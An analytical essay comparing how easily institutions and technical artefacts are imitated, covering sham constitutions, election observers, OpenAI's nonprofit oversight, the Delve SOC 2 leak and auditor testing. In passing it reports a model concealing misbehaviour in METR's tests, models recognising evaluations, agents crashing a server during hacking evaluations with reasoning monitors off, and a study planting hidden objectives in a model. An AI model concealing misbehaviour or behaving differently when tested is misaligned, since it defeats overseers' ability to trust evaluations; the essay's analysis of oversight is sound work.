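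Anyone can check a smoke alarm by holding a smoking match under it, and can repeat the test ten times in a few minutes. An oversight board meant to stop a company from releasing dangerous products is harder to check. In most years a serious board and a decorative one both meet, read reports and approve minutes. They behave differently only when a product is dangerous and stopping it would cost the company a lot of money, and members might lose their seats for doing so. Outsiders can't create that situation to test the board, and may never hear of it when it happens.

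The difference in time can be put in numbers. If each test has a chance *p* of exposing an imitation, then

chance that the imitation survives *n* tests = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A fake alarm that beeps at random might pass each test with probability *p* = 0.5, which gives it a 0.1% chance of passing ten in a row. If the board faces a costly decision in half of all years and outsiders learn of half the bad ones, a decorative board has a 25% chance of being exposed each year and a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of going five years without exposure.

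A copy of a working program works as well as the original, but someone who copies the rules of a respected court doesn't also get judges who are willing to rule against the government.

### States that copy other states

Much of the evidence on imitation institutions comes from poor countries, which have spent decades copying the institutions of rich ones. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) calls the result isomorphic mimicry. A government adopts the outward forms of organisations that work elsewhere, which hides the fact that its own don't work. The term comes from biology. Krause (2012), in *Development*, gives the example of an edible butterfly that avoids being eaten by looking like a less edible species. Meyer and Rowan's concept of decoupling is similar, but isomorphic mimicry places more emphasis on where the form comes from and who rewards it.

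After violence in the Solomon Islands in the early 2000s, an international mission helped to restore the justice system. Its showpieces were a modern courthouse and jail, which cost millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. This example supports the argument as a whole but not the premise that form is cheap, because the buildings were expensive and still did little for justice. A relying party therefore shouldn't treat heavy spending on an institution as proof that it works.

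Mozambique averaged a B for changing its laws and formal procedures and a C for putting them into practice, under a donor framework for grading how governments manage public money. In India, researchers visited rural schools in 1996 and found 48% of teachers absent. A national programme then expanded budgets, buildings, hiring and training. When the researchers returned in 2008, enrolment was higher and many schools were in better condition, but their preliminary figure for absent teachers was again 48%.

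The Indian researchers tested an institution's function by turning up and counting. The New York State Comptroller's staff did something similar when they called the city's hotline to see where complaints about hiring tools ended up. Institutions' routine functions are therefore fairly easy to test, so the argument should be limited to what institutions are supposed to do on rare and costly occasions.

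The 2017 book *Building State Capability* explains why mimicry can last. An organisation needs legitimacy to attract money and staff, and it can gain this through results or by imitating organisations that people already respect. Imitation works when outsiders judge the organisation on its inputs and procedures. For example, a ministry pays examiners to test drivers, and licensing only those who pass is meant to make the roads safer. If the ministry only has to report how many tests its examiners carried out, it will look successful even if they sell passes. Public bodies are also often monopolies, so people can't switch to a rival police force the way they can switch restaurants.

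Pritchett and colleagues also estimated how long weak states would take to catch up with Singapore if they kept improving at their average pace since independence:

years needed = remaining gap / (progress so far / years since independence)

On a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar had reached 2.5 after sixty years. At that rate, it would need another 7.5 / (1.5 / 60) = 300 years to reach Singapore's score. For the 15 weakest countries, the average over three such indices was 672 years. These figures assume a constant rate of progress over centuries, and the indices rest on subjective ratings. A state may also be weak because it is poor or at war, without anyone being deceived. The estimates therefore show that states can go without working institutions for a very long time, but not how much of this is due to imitation.

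An institution can also work well without having the expected form. The Dutch government pays for children to attend schools of their choice instead of running most schools through a large ministry, and its pupils score at or slightly above the average for rich countries. An inspector with a checklist based on other countries' ministries might fail the Dutch system. A regulator who requires every AI company to have the same kind of safety board could likewise fail a company that manages safety well in another way.

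Krause argues that mimicry has a place and that reformers should not dismiss it entirely. One reason to agree is that the form sometimes comes first and the function later. Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, points out that decades of non-binding frameworks on data protection shaped the GDPR, the EU's binding privacy law. He calls norms of this kind "iterative", and uses "substitutive" for declarations that take the place of enforcement. He suggests looking for four features in a draft declaration:

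- a date for reviewing it or for its expiry
- a timetable for turning it into a binding rule
- specific duties for identifiable actors
- some monitoring or reporting

Floridi judges the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi to be mostly substitutive. He thinks each new one weakens the rest, as printing money weakens a currency, and that people at risk from AI may wrongly believe someone is protecting them. He says he would be proved wrong by evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. His evidence comes mainly from reading the texts, which can show that they lack enforcement but not how people responded.

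### Sham constitutions

Constitutions make it possible to compare form with function across most of the world, because the form is a public text. In "Sham Constitutions" (2013), the legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg measured how far governments keep their constitutional promises. Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2023), in *The comparative constitutional compliance database*, describe the method. Law and Versteeg coded 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2010, looking for 15 rights, including freedom from torture, fair trials and education. For each right that its constitution promised, a country earned up to one point, depending on how well it protected that right in practice. Then

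score = points earned on promised rights / number of promised rights

A country that promised 12 rights, fully protected three and half-protected two would score 4/12, or 0.33. One that promised only three rights and protected all of them would score 1, even if it respected no others.

Before the article appeared, Law acknowledged in I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012) that countries that promise little do fairly well in his ranking however they behave. He ranked Sudan last and Zimbabwe second to last. Uganda was not among the worst 25, although a lecturer at Makerere University had just called its constitution "an elaborate farce".

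Versteeg later told UVA Today that only 12.3% of the countries whose constitutions prohibit torture fully uphold the ban. A reader who assumed that a country with a ban fully upholds it would be wrong about seven times in eight. Countries without a ban may do even worse, so the figure doesn't show that the bans are useless.

The measurement problems in this research are evidence that an institution's function is hard to test. Law and Versteeg could read every constitution, but they had to combine five sources to find out what governments did, and they used literacy and life expectancy as stand-ins for the rights to education and health. The V-Dem project asks experts on each country to rate how far its government respects the constitution. Gutmann and colleagues found that these experts had rated Afghanistan before 1919 and Algeria before 1962, when neither country was independent or had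 a national constitution. Engineers would be unlikely to make the same mistake with a car's fuel economy, because they measure it by testing the car.

Gutmann and colleagues built a database covering 14 constitutional rules in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. They found that governments comply more where the constitution allows a head of state or government to be dismissed for violating it. This is a correlation, and countries with law-abiding governments may be more willing to adopt such a clause. But it fits the idea that an institution is harder to keep as a sham when its members are punished for breaking the rules.

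An imitation institution may also do harm that having no institution would not. Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, argue that a long list of rights gives a government excuses to ignore those it dislikes, so adding rights to a constitution can weaken the protection of rights in practice. They examined this with a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile and with data on many countries from 1946 to 2018.

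### Election observers who approve bad elections

Much like auditors, election observers watch a process, compare it with stated criteria and publish a verdict for people who could not watch it themselves. A government that expects criticism from experienced observers can invite friendlier ones as well, and both groups will have badges, vehicles and press conferences.

In November 2004, Ukraine held a presidential runoff. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a Russian-dominated group of former Soviet countries, endorsed the vote. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe reported serious failings. Television viewers saw two international missions disagree and had little way to tell which had done better work. Twelve days after the vote, Ukraine's Supreme Court annulled the result because of fraud.

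The friendly mission looked credible enough to reassure anyone who wanted reassurance. But its credibility did not last long, because another institution examined the evidence and was willing to rule against the government's preferred candidate.

### Why a certificate has force only while people accept it

The philosopher John Searle gave an account of what institutions are made of in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). People assign a function to a thing that it could not perform through its physical properties alone, and the function lasts as long as enough people accept it. Searle called this a status function and gave it a general form:

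*X* counts as *Y* in context *C*

A wall keeps people out because it is too high to climb. If it crumbles to a line of stones, it can still mark a border, but only while people on both sides treat it as one. Similarly, a piece of paper counts as permission to sell a medical device in a country because customs officers, hospitals and courts accept it.

A safety certificate gives permission, such as to enter a market or bid for a contract, and it gives information about a system. Only the first is a status function, because it requires only that people accept the certificate. Their acceptance cannot make the information true. If every hospital in a country accepts a worthless certificate, the system can be sold to all of them but is no safer than before.

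Hollow certificates tend to last longer than counterfeit ones. A counterfeit certificate, like a forged banknote, was never valid under the rules, so it stops working when people discover the forgery. A hollow certificate comes from the right body by the right procedure. Even when researchers show that the procedure misses the danger, the certificate remains valid until someone with authority changes the rules or withdraws it.

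Institutions differ in kind from artefacts such as smoke alarms because they need people's acceptance to work. It doesn't follow that people will notice a fake artefact sooner than a fake institution.

### Fake devices that lasted

People can test technical artefacts, but often they don't, or they do it badly. James McCormick, a British businessman, sold thousands of bomb detectors called the ADE 651 to Iraq. Each was little more than an aerial on a hinge, with no working electronics. A simple blind test, in which neither the operator nor the observer knows which box holds the explosive, would have shown that the device did no better than chance, but officials who had bought the detectors had reasons not to want the test. A British court sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison in 2013, yet guards at Iraqi checkpoints went on using the detectors until at least 2016.

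Some artefacts can also detect when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did, which makes *p* in the formula above close to zero. Volkswagen's fraud lasted at least six years, longer than many sham boards would be likely to last.

A third difficulty is that complex software has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷ different requests of just ten tokens. Testers have to sample, and a clean sample proves less than it seems to. If *n* random requests produce no failure, testers can be 95% confident only that

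failure rate ≤ about 3/*n*

After 3,000 clean answers, the model could still fail once in a thousand requests. With a million requests a day, that would be a thousand failures a day. The calculation also assumes the test requests are a random sample of real ones. People trying to cause harm choose their requests carefully, so they may find failures much more often.

Finally, every technical test depends on people who choose it, run it and guard the keys that sign the results. A company that controls these people can get a misleading result from equipment that works correctly. In practice, therefore, nobody relies on an artefact alone, although this does not refute the argument.

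### What a sham institution would find it hard to produce

Institutions also leave evidence, some of which is hard to fake. A captive court, for example, would usually avoid ruling against the government that pays it. If, hypothetically, independent courts ruled against the government in 30% of important cases and captive courts in 2%, a single ruling against the government would raise the probability that a court is independent from 50% to about 94% (the likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.02 = 15). A ruling in the government's favour would lower it from 50% to only about 42%, because independent courts often rule for the government too.

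The Ukrainian court's decision was evidence of this sort, and so was METR's unflattering report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI could have refused to approve. An assessor whose 50 published reports were all favourable would have given readers much less evidence.

Whoever runs a sham institution can fake such evidence by accepting small defeats. A government might let its court overrule it on parking fines, and a company might let its board delay a minor product for a week. How much the government or company gave up therefore matters more than how often it was overruled. Important cases are also rare, and if a new institution hasn't had one yet, observers can't tell whether it is a sham or just untested.

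### A signed log and an AI model

A signed evaluation log comes close to the kind of artefact that the argument has in mind. It records each question, each answer, the settings and the time, and the evaluator adds a digital signature that anyone can check with a public key. Entries can also form a chain, in which each new hash depends on the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entry *i*)

If somebody alters entry 40 in a log of 1,000 entries, every hash from the fortieth onwards changes. A computer can check the chain of hashes in moments, anyone can repeat the check, and a forger without the key cannot pass it. The argument is right about the narrow job of showing that nobody has changed the record since the evaluator signed it.

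But the company that holds the key can sign a log of a test that never took place. It can also change entry 40, recalculate the remaining 961 hashes and sign the new version without being detected, unless an outsider already has a copy of the last hash. Someone independent therefore has to hold the key or receive the hashes during the test. The log shows only that a record is unaltered, so readers depend on an institution to know that the record was true when it was made.

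An AI model is a technical artefact, but people who want to know whether it is safe face some of the same problems as they do with institutions. Testers can copy a model, reset it and put it in the same invented dilemma a thousand times, which they could never do with a board. However, the Volkswagen problem arises here too, because the model may recognise the dilemma as a test. As with a board, people most want to know how an advanced model will act when it could gain from acting badly and nobody seems to be watching. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol concealed some of its misbehaviour.

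### The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI

OpenAI's governance is a good test of the argument because its outward form is unusually strong. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI made 20 concessions. In decisions about safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks and can halt a model's release.

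In September 2026, lawyers from two advocacy groups examined what the public could find out about each concession. They published the result as Not For Private Gain (2026). The groups regard the restructuring as "a major loss for the public", so they aren't neutral, but they mark several items in OpenAI's favour. Their 20 ratings come to the following totals:

| Critics' rating | Number | Examples |
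|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; published charter; the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee's contractual right of approval; directors' training; regular meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Board committees of independent directors; the first annual public report |
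| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions; giving the nonprofit enough staff and resources |

The pattern roughly fits the argument. Four of the five items the critics could confirm concern outward form: where the offices are, who holds a special class of shares, how the mission is worded and whether the charter is on the website. They could confirm very little about how people at OpenAI behave, and "presumed compliant" mostly means that nothing public suggests a breach.

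The exception is the committee's power over releases, for which there is sworn testimony. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, told a court in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models. On many other occasions, he said, its questions had caused a delay, and the company had not pushed back. Such evidence would be less likely if the committee had no real power. Its strength depends on details that OpenAI has not published, including which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. A three-day delay to a minor update would show much less than a two-month delay to a flagship model.

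The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much more damaging case. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. It was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning on those evaluations. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, so they can't say whether it failed, was not informed or gave advice that the company ignored.

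OpenAI's own account is more favourable in some respects. OpenAI called the incident a possible "warning shot", said that the committee would oversee the investigation, and announced new safeguards and slower training while it updated its safety framework. These measures are a real sacrifice for a company racing its competitors. They show that OpenAI can restrain itself after a disaster, but not that the nonprofit made it do so. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff and may have been speaking loosely, but the remark doesn't suggest that he sees overseeing the company as the nonprofit's main work.

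Two structural facts count more heavily against the nonprofit. When the critics wrote, every member of its board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so most of the nonprofit's directors could overrule the company only by overruling a board they also sat on. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name another director who would serve only the nonprofit. The critics also found no public sign that the committee, whose members work part-time, has dedicated staff, though this doesn't prove it has none. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to publish the wording of the committee's rights and the resources it receives, which OpenAI could do without revealing anything about its models.

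The evidence doesn't justify either calling the nonprofit's oversight a sham or relying on it. Nearly a year after the restructuring, outsiders could confirm most of the oversight's formal structure but only fragments of how it worked in practice, whereas they could have identified a faulty technical device, such as a smoke alarm, sooner.

### Where an audit falls

An audit combines a technical result with an institutional promise. The result is the score a particular model got on a particular test. The promise is that the auditor chose a test that bears on the danger, reported it fully and will say so if things change, and that somebody will act on a bad result. Anyone relying on the audit needs all of this to hold, so the probabilities multiply. If there is a 99% chance that the test result is genuine, a 60% chance that a genuine result bears on the danger, and a 50% chance that anyone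 would act on a failure in a relevant test, the audit has about a 30% chance of protecting anyone (0.99 × 0.6 × 0.5). Making the result impossible to forge leaves that figure at about 30%. Raising the chance of action to 90% brings it to about 53%.

Rigorous tests don't make an institution independent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the American government, and Hatheway accepts that its security tests may be rigorous. But she doesn't count it as independent, because it works through voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

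Someone who wants to fake an audit will usually fake whichever part is easiest. Signed logs, commitments and proofs make the score hard to fake, but they don't protect the choice of test, the wording of the report or the response to a failure, which are mostly institutional. In that limited sense, the argument that institutions are easier to imitate than technical artefacts is right about audits, and it will become stronger as the technical tools improve.

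The claim that institutions are easier to imitate than technical artefacts holds only as a matter of degree. How long an imitation lasts depends on how often someone tests it in a way that could expose it, and on whether outsiders see the result. Devices usually face more of these tests, with more visible results, but the two groups overlap. Volkswagen's software went undetected for years, while a court discredited the friendly observers in Ukraine within two weeks. Nobody appears to have measured how long imitations of each kind survive, so the premises support only a claim about what is typical. They are most secure when a simple device that a hostile tester can try under real conditions is compared with a board that has never had to make an expensive decision, and least secure when the artefact is an AI model that can tell when someone is testing it.

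## How counterfeit and hollow assurance is detected

How long an imitation goes undetected depends partly on what outsiders can see, and they usually see very little of a security audit. Companies keep their SOC 2 reports confidential, so a buyer who reads one can't tell whether hundreds of other companies received the same text. In March 2026 an anonymous group published an analysis of hundreds of leaked draft reports and accused Delve, a startup that sells software for getting through such audits, of faking its customers' compliance. Delve denies this.

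### The leaked Delve drafts

Delve promised to get companies through security audits in days instead of months. Its customers included AI companies such as Lovable, Wispr Flow and LiteLLM. According to *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the leaked draft reports came from a spreadsheet that was public until late December 2025, when an anonymous email alerted hundreds of customers. Delve's chief executive confirmed to them that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports.

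In an ordinary SOC 2 examination, the company describes its systems and security controls. An independent accountant designs tests, examines the evidence and writes the conclusions. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report covers how well they worked over a period. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 drafts in the leak, 259 of them Type II.

DeepDelver searched the drafts for a sentence about software that scans employees' devices and found it in 493 of the 494. It found an ungrammatical sentence about security policies in 492. These searches don't show that whole reports were identical, but DeepDelver also compared reports side by side, and claims that customers supplied only a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and an organisation chart.

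Some customers had not yet filled in even those parts. According to DeepDelver, their drafts already contained the auditor's tests, the results and the final verdict.

A few rows of the spreadsheet held meaningless entries such as "g" and "sdf", and DeepDelver found the same letters in place of a company's name in the matching drafts. The wording also changed in batches. For example, drafts from early August 2025 onwards added a missing "The" to the start of a sentence about organisation charts. One draft had one audit firm's cover but another firm's licence number under the conclusion.

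Delve's chief executive told customers that the accusations were false and their audit reports were valid. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, quotes him as blaming "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". Inc. reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates.

Some of these signs may have innocent explanations. Any template produces shared wording and changes in batches, and the meaningless entries may show only that somebody was testing the software. Conclusions written in advance are harder to explain, because an accountant can't know the result of a test before doing it.

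DeepDelver reports that Delve told one customer the drafts were only a starting point. Writing the conclusions first would still be bad practice, but the final reports could be true if the auditors later did every test and corrected the text where necessary. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports and says that only the auditor's digital signature changed. The text would also have stayed the same if an auditor had done the tests and found every prewritten conclusion correct. The auditors' working papers could show whether they did the tests, because the papers should record what evidence the auditors asked for, when they asked and what they received.

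Customers can also compare a report with what they know about their own company. DeepDelver says the standard text described an inspection of records for a sample of new contractors and regular board meetings, although the author's company had no contractors and didn't hold regular board meetings. If true, this is stronger evidence than shared wording. But it comes from an anonymous witness who admits that their company adopted false board minutes and kept quiet about false claims while trying to win customers.

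The accusations may not apply equally to every Delve customer. DeepDelver found that the auditor's tests and conclusions in Lovable's final report were specific to Lovable, although the description of Lovable's systems seemed to come from Delve's template.

### The legal position

The Tech reports that Y Combinator, an early investor in Delve, removed the company, and Inc. reports that the AI companies Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced moves to rival platforms. These business decisions are not findings that Delve committed fraud.

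Bloomberg Law reports a proposed federal class action over a March data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting company. The plaintiffs accuse Mercor and two of its vendors, Delve and LiteLLM, of negligently failing to protect workers' and job seekers' personal information. A class action remains "proposed" until a judge agrees that the plaintiffs may represent everyone affected. ComplianceHub describes another suit, filed on 1 April 2026, against Mercor alone.

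No court appears to have published a ruling on whether Delve fabricated audits. A ruling that Delve was negligent would not necessarily settle that question, because a company can be careless without inventing evidence.

### No incidents in 259 reports

All 259 Type II drafts stated that the auditor could not test how the company handled security incidents, because there had been none. If each company has the same chance *r* of a reported incident during the period, and the companies are independent of one another, then

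chance that none of the 259 has an incident = (1 − *r*)²⁵⁹

| Chance of an incident at each company | Chance of no incident at any of them |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 2 in a million |
| 1% | about 7% |
| 0.1% | about 77% |

The result therefore depends heavily on a rate that nobody has measured for these companies. The rate must also cover the same period as the reports, which DeepDelver says was about three months. If the chance of an incident is 5% in a year, it is about 1.3% in three months, and the probability of 259 clean reports is about 3.6%, which is unlikely but far from impossible.

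The companies may not be statistically independent either. Many were startups, and startups with little security monitoring may all fail to notice incidents. Suppose every company has the same incident rate, which is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. The probability of 259 clean reports is then about 39%. Using the average rate of 2.55% and assuming independence would give about 0.1%.

A small probability also has to be compared with the probability of the same reports under another explanation, because it isn't the probability that the companies are innocent. If the sentence was part of a template, it would certainly appear in all 259 drafts. The clean reports are therefore about 13 times as likely under the template explanation at an incident rate of 1% (1 / 0.074), and more than 500,000 times as likely at 5%. But even if the drafts came from a template, the final reports could still be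 accurate if the auditors checked and corrected the drafts.

Other evidence in the drafts depends less on the assumed rate of security incidents. All 259 contain statements that the company had lost no customers and had made no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities. If each company had a 10% chance of such a change in three months, the probability that none made one would be about 1 in 700 billion.

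The most revealing statement was about a control on whether the company had insurance against cyberattacks. The conclusion in every Type II draft was that the auditor couldn't test this because there had been no cyber incidents. A company can have insurance without having had an incident, so an auditor who had read the question would probably have noticed that the reason made no sense. The sentence was also missing the same word each time.

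### Why a breach does not prove a certificate false

In early 2026, attackers put malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM's software, which lets programs use many AI models through one interface. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) explains that they had first compromised Trivy, another company's security scanner, which LiteLLM's automated build process then installed. The malicious versions were available for only 40 minutes. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that 2,500 organisations were affected, but said the figure needed independent verification.

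LiteLLM then left Delve, according to TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*. LiteLLM announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that it had completed a new certification with Vanta, another compliance company, and that an independent auditor had validated the result.

On 21 October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key committed to a public code repository in May, which led to the theft of three access tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit and to approve the malicious packages.

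Well-audited companies also suffer breaches, because an auditor checks a sample of controls over a limited period and attackers need only one way in. If 2% of companies with honest certificates and 4% of those with false ones had a serious breach in a year, a breach would raise an initial 10% chance that a company's certificate was false to only about 18%.

The details of a breach can be more informative. If LiteLLM's new report covered May and recorded no problems with how the company stored its keys, the auditor missed a serious one. That would be a reason to ask how the auditor checked, but an honest auditor can miss a single file. If the report covered an earlier period, a key exposed in May doesn't contradict it.

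The first breach adds little to the case against Delve, since a thorough auditor might also have failed to foresee that the attack would come through a security scanner. The leaked drafts are better evidence of what the auditor did than any later attack.

### Comparing many reports

In the United States, accounting firms already examine samples of other firms' work, a process called peer review. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, told reviewers to look for SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Such work is "nonconforming", meaning that it falls short of professional standards in some important respect.

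Reviewers often compare about five SOC 2 engagements, according to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows*. Five should be enough to notice a firm that copies every report. But if a firm copies only 30% of its reports, a random sample of five has about a 47% chance of including at least two copies for the reviewer to match.

Reviewers should also consider which parts of the reports match. The accountant's formal statement of responsibilities should be similar in every report, but the description of a bank's systems should differ from the description of a chatbot company's. Shared mistakes are especially useful for showing that the text has a common source, because two people are unlikely to leave out the same word by chance. They don't show whether anybody carried out the tests.

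Lema AI, which sells tools for assessing vendors, points out that a new audit firm can enrol in peer review and win customers before anyone has reviewed its work. A buyer can still look for a firm's peer-review record. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, collected 24,041 such records and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which sells compliance software.

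Pass rates are another pattern that appears only across many audits. DeepDelver says Delve assured customers that it had never failed an audit. Such a record may just mean that companies fix their problems before the final report. But if someone has an independent estimate of how many applicants are unsafe, they can calculate how lenient the auditor must be:

share of unsafe applicants passed ≥ (overall pass rate − share of applicants that are safe) / share that are unsafe

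Suppose an auditor passes 99% of applicants, and separate tests show that 10% are unsafe. Even if the auditor passed every safe applicant, it must have passed at least 90% of the unsafe ones, since (0.99 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.9. If only 1% of applicants are unsafe, that minimum falls to zero, so the pass rate alone doesn't show that the auditor passed any unsafe applicants.

Numerical results can also cluster just inside a limit, as Gujarat's pollution readings did. If 40 results are very close to a limit and each is equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that four or fewer fall outside it is about 1 in 11 million. But a company that keeps improving its product until it barely passes will honestly produce the same cluster, so someone has to measure again to find the cause.

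### Repeating the examination

A second examiner can expose tests that the first one skipped or invented, which is why Gujarat's back-checks were useful. Checking a sample of the work can be enough. If the first examiner claims to have inspected the records of 50 employees, asking for ten of those records may show that the inspection never took place.

A second examination can check the first only if it happens soon afterwards or uses records that nobody could have altered since. LiteLLM's new audit may show that its controls were working when the new auditor looked, but it can't show whether the earlier report was accurate, because the company could have changed its controls in between.

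Two examiners who use the same inadequate standard will make the same mistake. If both ask a chatbot only the plain weapon question from the earlier example, their agreement is good evidence that they ran the test but almost no evidence that the chatbot is safe.

### Planting defects

Someone can test whether an auditor would notice a danger by deliberately planting one in the system being audited. Companies test airport screeners and software reviewers this way. The method measures how often an auditor passes something unsafe, which is hard to learn any other way.

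Suppose a good auditor finds 80% of defects and a poor one finds 10%. If someone plants five defects and the auditor's chances of finding them are independent,

chance that the good auditor misses all five = 0.2⁵ = 0.00032

chance that the poor auditor misses all five = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The good auditor would miss all five about 3 times in 10,000, and the poor one about 59% of the time. Someone who was 99% sure the auditor was the good one should be only about 5% sure after five misses.

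The result is much weaker if the planted defects resemble one another. A good auditor who doesn't know about one kind of attack might miss five examples of it, and as evidence those misses would be closer to one miss than to five. The defects should therefore vary in kind and difficulty.

In 2010 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for the US Congress, used this method on Energy Star, the federal label for energy-efficient products. They submitted 20 products that didn't exist and obtained certification for 15, including an alarm clock powered by petrol. Submitting such a product tests whether anyone looks at applications at all, but measuring an examiner's skill requires subtler defects.

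AI researchers have tried a more demanding version. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. One model and four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, but the experiment shows how planted defects could help measure the value of an auditor's access as well as the auditor's skill.

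A company that tests an auditor by planting defects should put them in a separate copy of its system, so that customers don't encounter them. The person who plants them must not tell the auditor where they are, but must keep a record so that nobody later mistakes them for real defects. Auditors may object to the deception, but they could agree in advance that some of their assignments will contain planted defects, without being told which. This might make them more careful with every assignment.

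Planted defects can also expose a hollow standard. If a certifier follows the standard correctly and still certifies a company whose chatbot readily helps with weapons, buyers learn that the certificate is no evidence about that danger.

### TRUSTe's seals

Another way to test a certifier is to look at how its certified companies behave. Benjamin Edelman did this for TRUSTe's privacy seals in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). He compared websites with and without the seal, using safety ratings from a separate service, and found that sites with the seal were more likely to be untrustworthy. This remained true when he limited the comparison to complex commercial sites, so the reason wasn't just that simple sites seldom apply for seals. A competing programme, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites with its seal were slightly more likely to be trustworthy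 than sites without it.

A certificate can be a bad sign if untrustworthy companies are more likely to apply for it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 websites are untrustworthy, and that half of those apply for a seal but only 20% of the trustworthy sites do. If the certifier approves every applicant, 230 sites get a seal, and 50 of them, or 22%, are untrustworthy. Among the 770 sites without a seal, only 6.5% are. A visitor would be better off choosing a site without a seal, even though certification made no site worse.

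If the certifier instead rejected 90% of the untrustworthy applicants, fewer than 3% of the sites with a seal would be untrustworthy, compared with about 12% of the rest. The comparison therefore depends on both who applies and who passes. For the same reason, certified companies doing better than uncertified ones doesn't prove that the certifier is strict, because it may be that only good companies applied.

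In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which had told the public that it rechecked certified companies every year. The FTC said that TRUSTe had failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

Edelman's comparison had given good reason to distrust the seals years earlier, without access to TRUSTe's files. But it couldn't show why they were unreliable. Proving that particular checks hadn't happened required the certifier's records.

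A comparison like Edelman's would need many certified and uncertified companies, and a measure of harm that doesn't come from the certifier. There are currently too few frontier AI companies for this. The comparison would be easier with hiring tools or customer-service chatbots, which many businesses use and outsiders can test.

### What one report can show

Most buyers have only one report to go on. They can still learn a good deal from what it says about the audit itself. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every evaluation report should explain six things:

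- who the auditors are, including their backgrounds and conflicts of interest
- what they evaluated and what they left out
- how they did the tests
- what access, time and other resources they had
- what protected the process from interference
- who reviewed the work or can challenge it

Staufer and colleagues found that most of the existing reports they examined left out important information, including auditors' conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had. If a report omits these details, readers shouldn't assume that the auditor had good access and no conflicts, especially since a good auditor could have said so in a sentence. But the omission doesn't prove that the auditor was biased or had poor access.

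Without METR's disclosure that OpenAI had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, readers would have trusted the results too much.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much a reader can conclude from an audit. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a system at level one to continuous verification at level four. Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as a baseline for frontier developers and level two as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

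Readers who know an audit's level know whether to treat a statement in the report as the auditor's finding or the company's claim. For example, a report might state that a company removed instructions for making biological weapons from a model's training data. At level one, the auditor may have had little more than the company's word for this, whereas at level four the auditor should have been able to detect a lie.

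An assurance level measures how strong the examination was, but not whether the auditor asked the right question. An auditor could also claim a higher level than the work deserves if nobody checks.

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* also suggests that readers of SOC 2 reports check whether the report covers the service they are buying, when the auditor did the tests and what has changed since. Readers should ask whether the findings make sense, too. Someone with only one Delve draft could have noticed that its conclusion about insurance had nothing to do with insurance, but not that 258 other drafts reported no incidents either.

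Asking for one underlying document is often more useful than reading the report again. DeepDelver says that many buyers never opened the company's report, but a few asked to see its penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. The company had paid for one but never had it done. A fabricated report can mention a test in a few words, but faking the results requires inventing much more detail, and a specialist may notice the mistakes.

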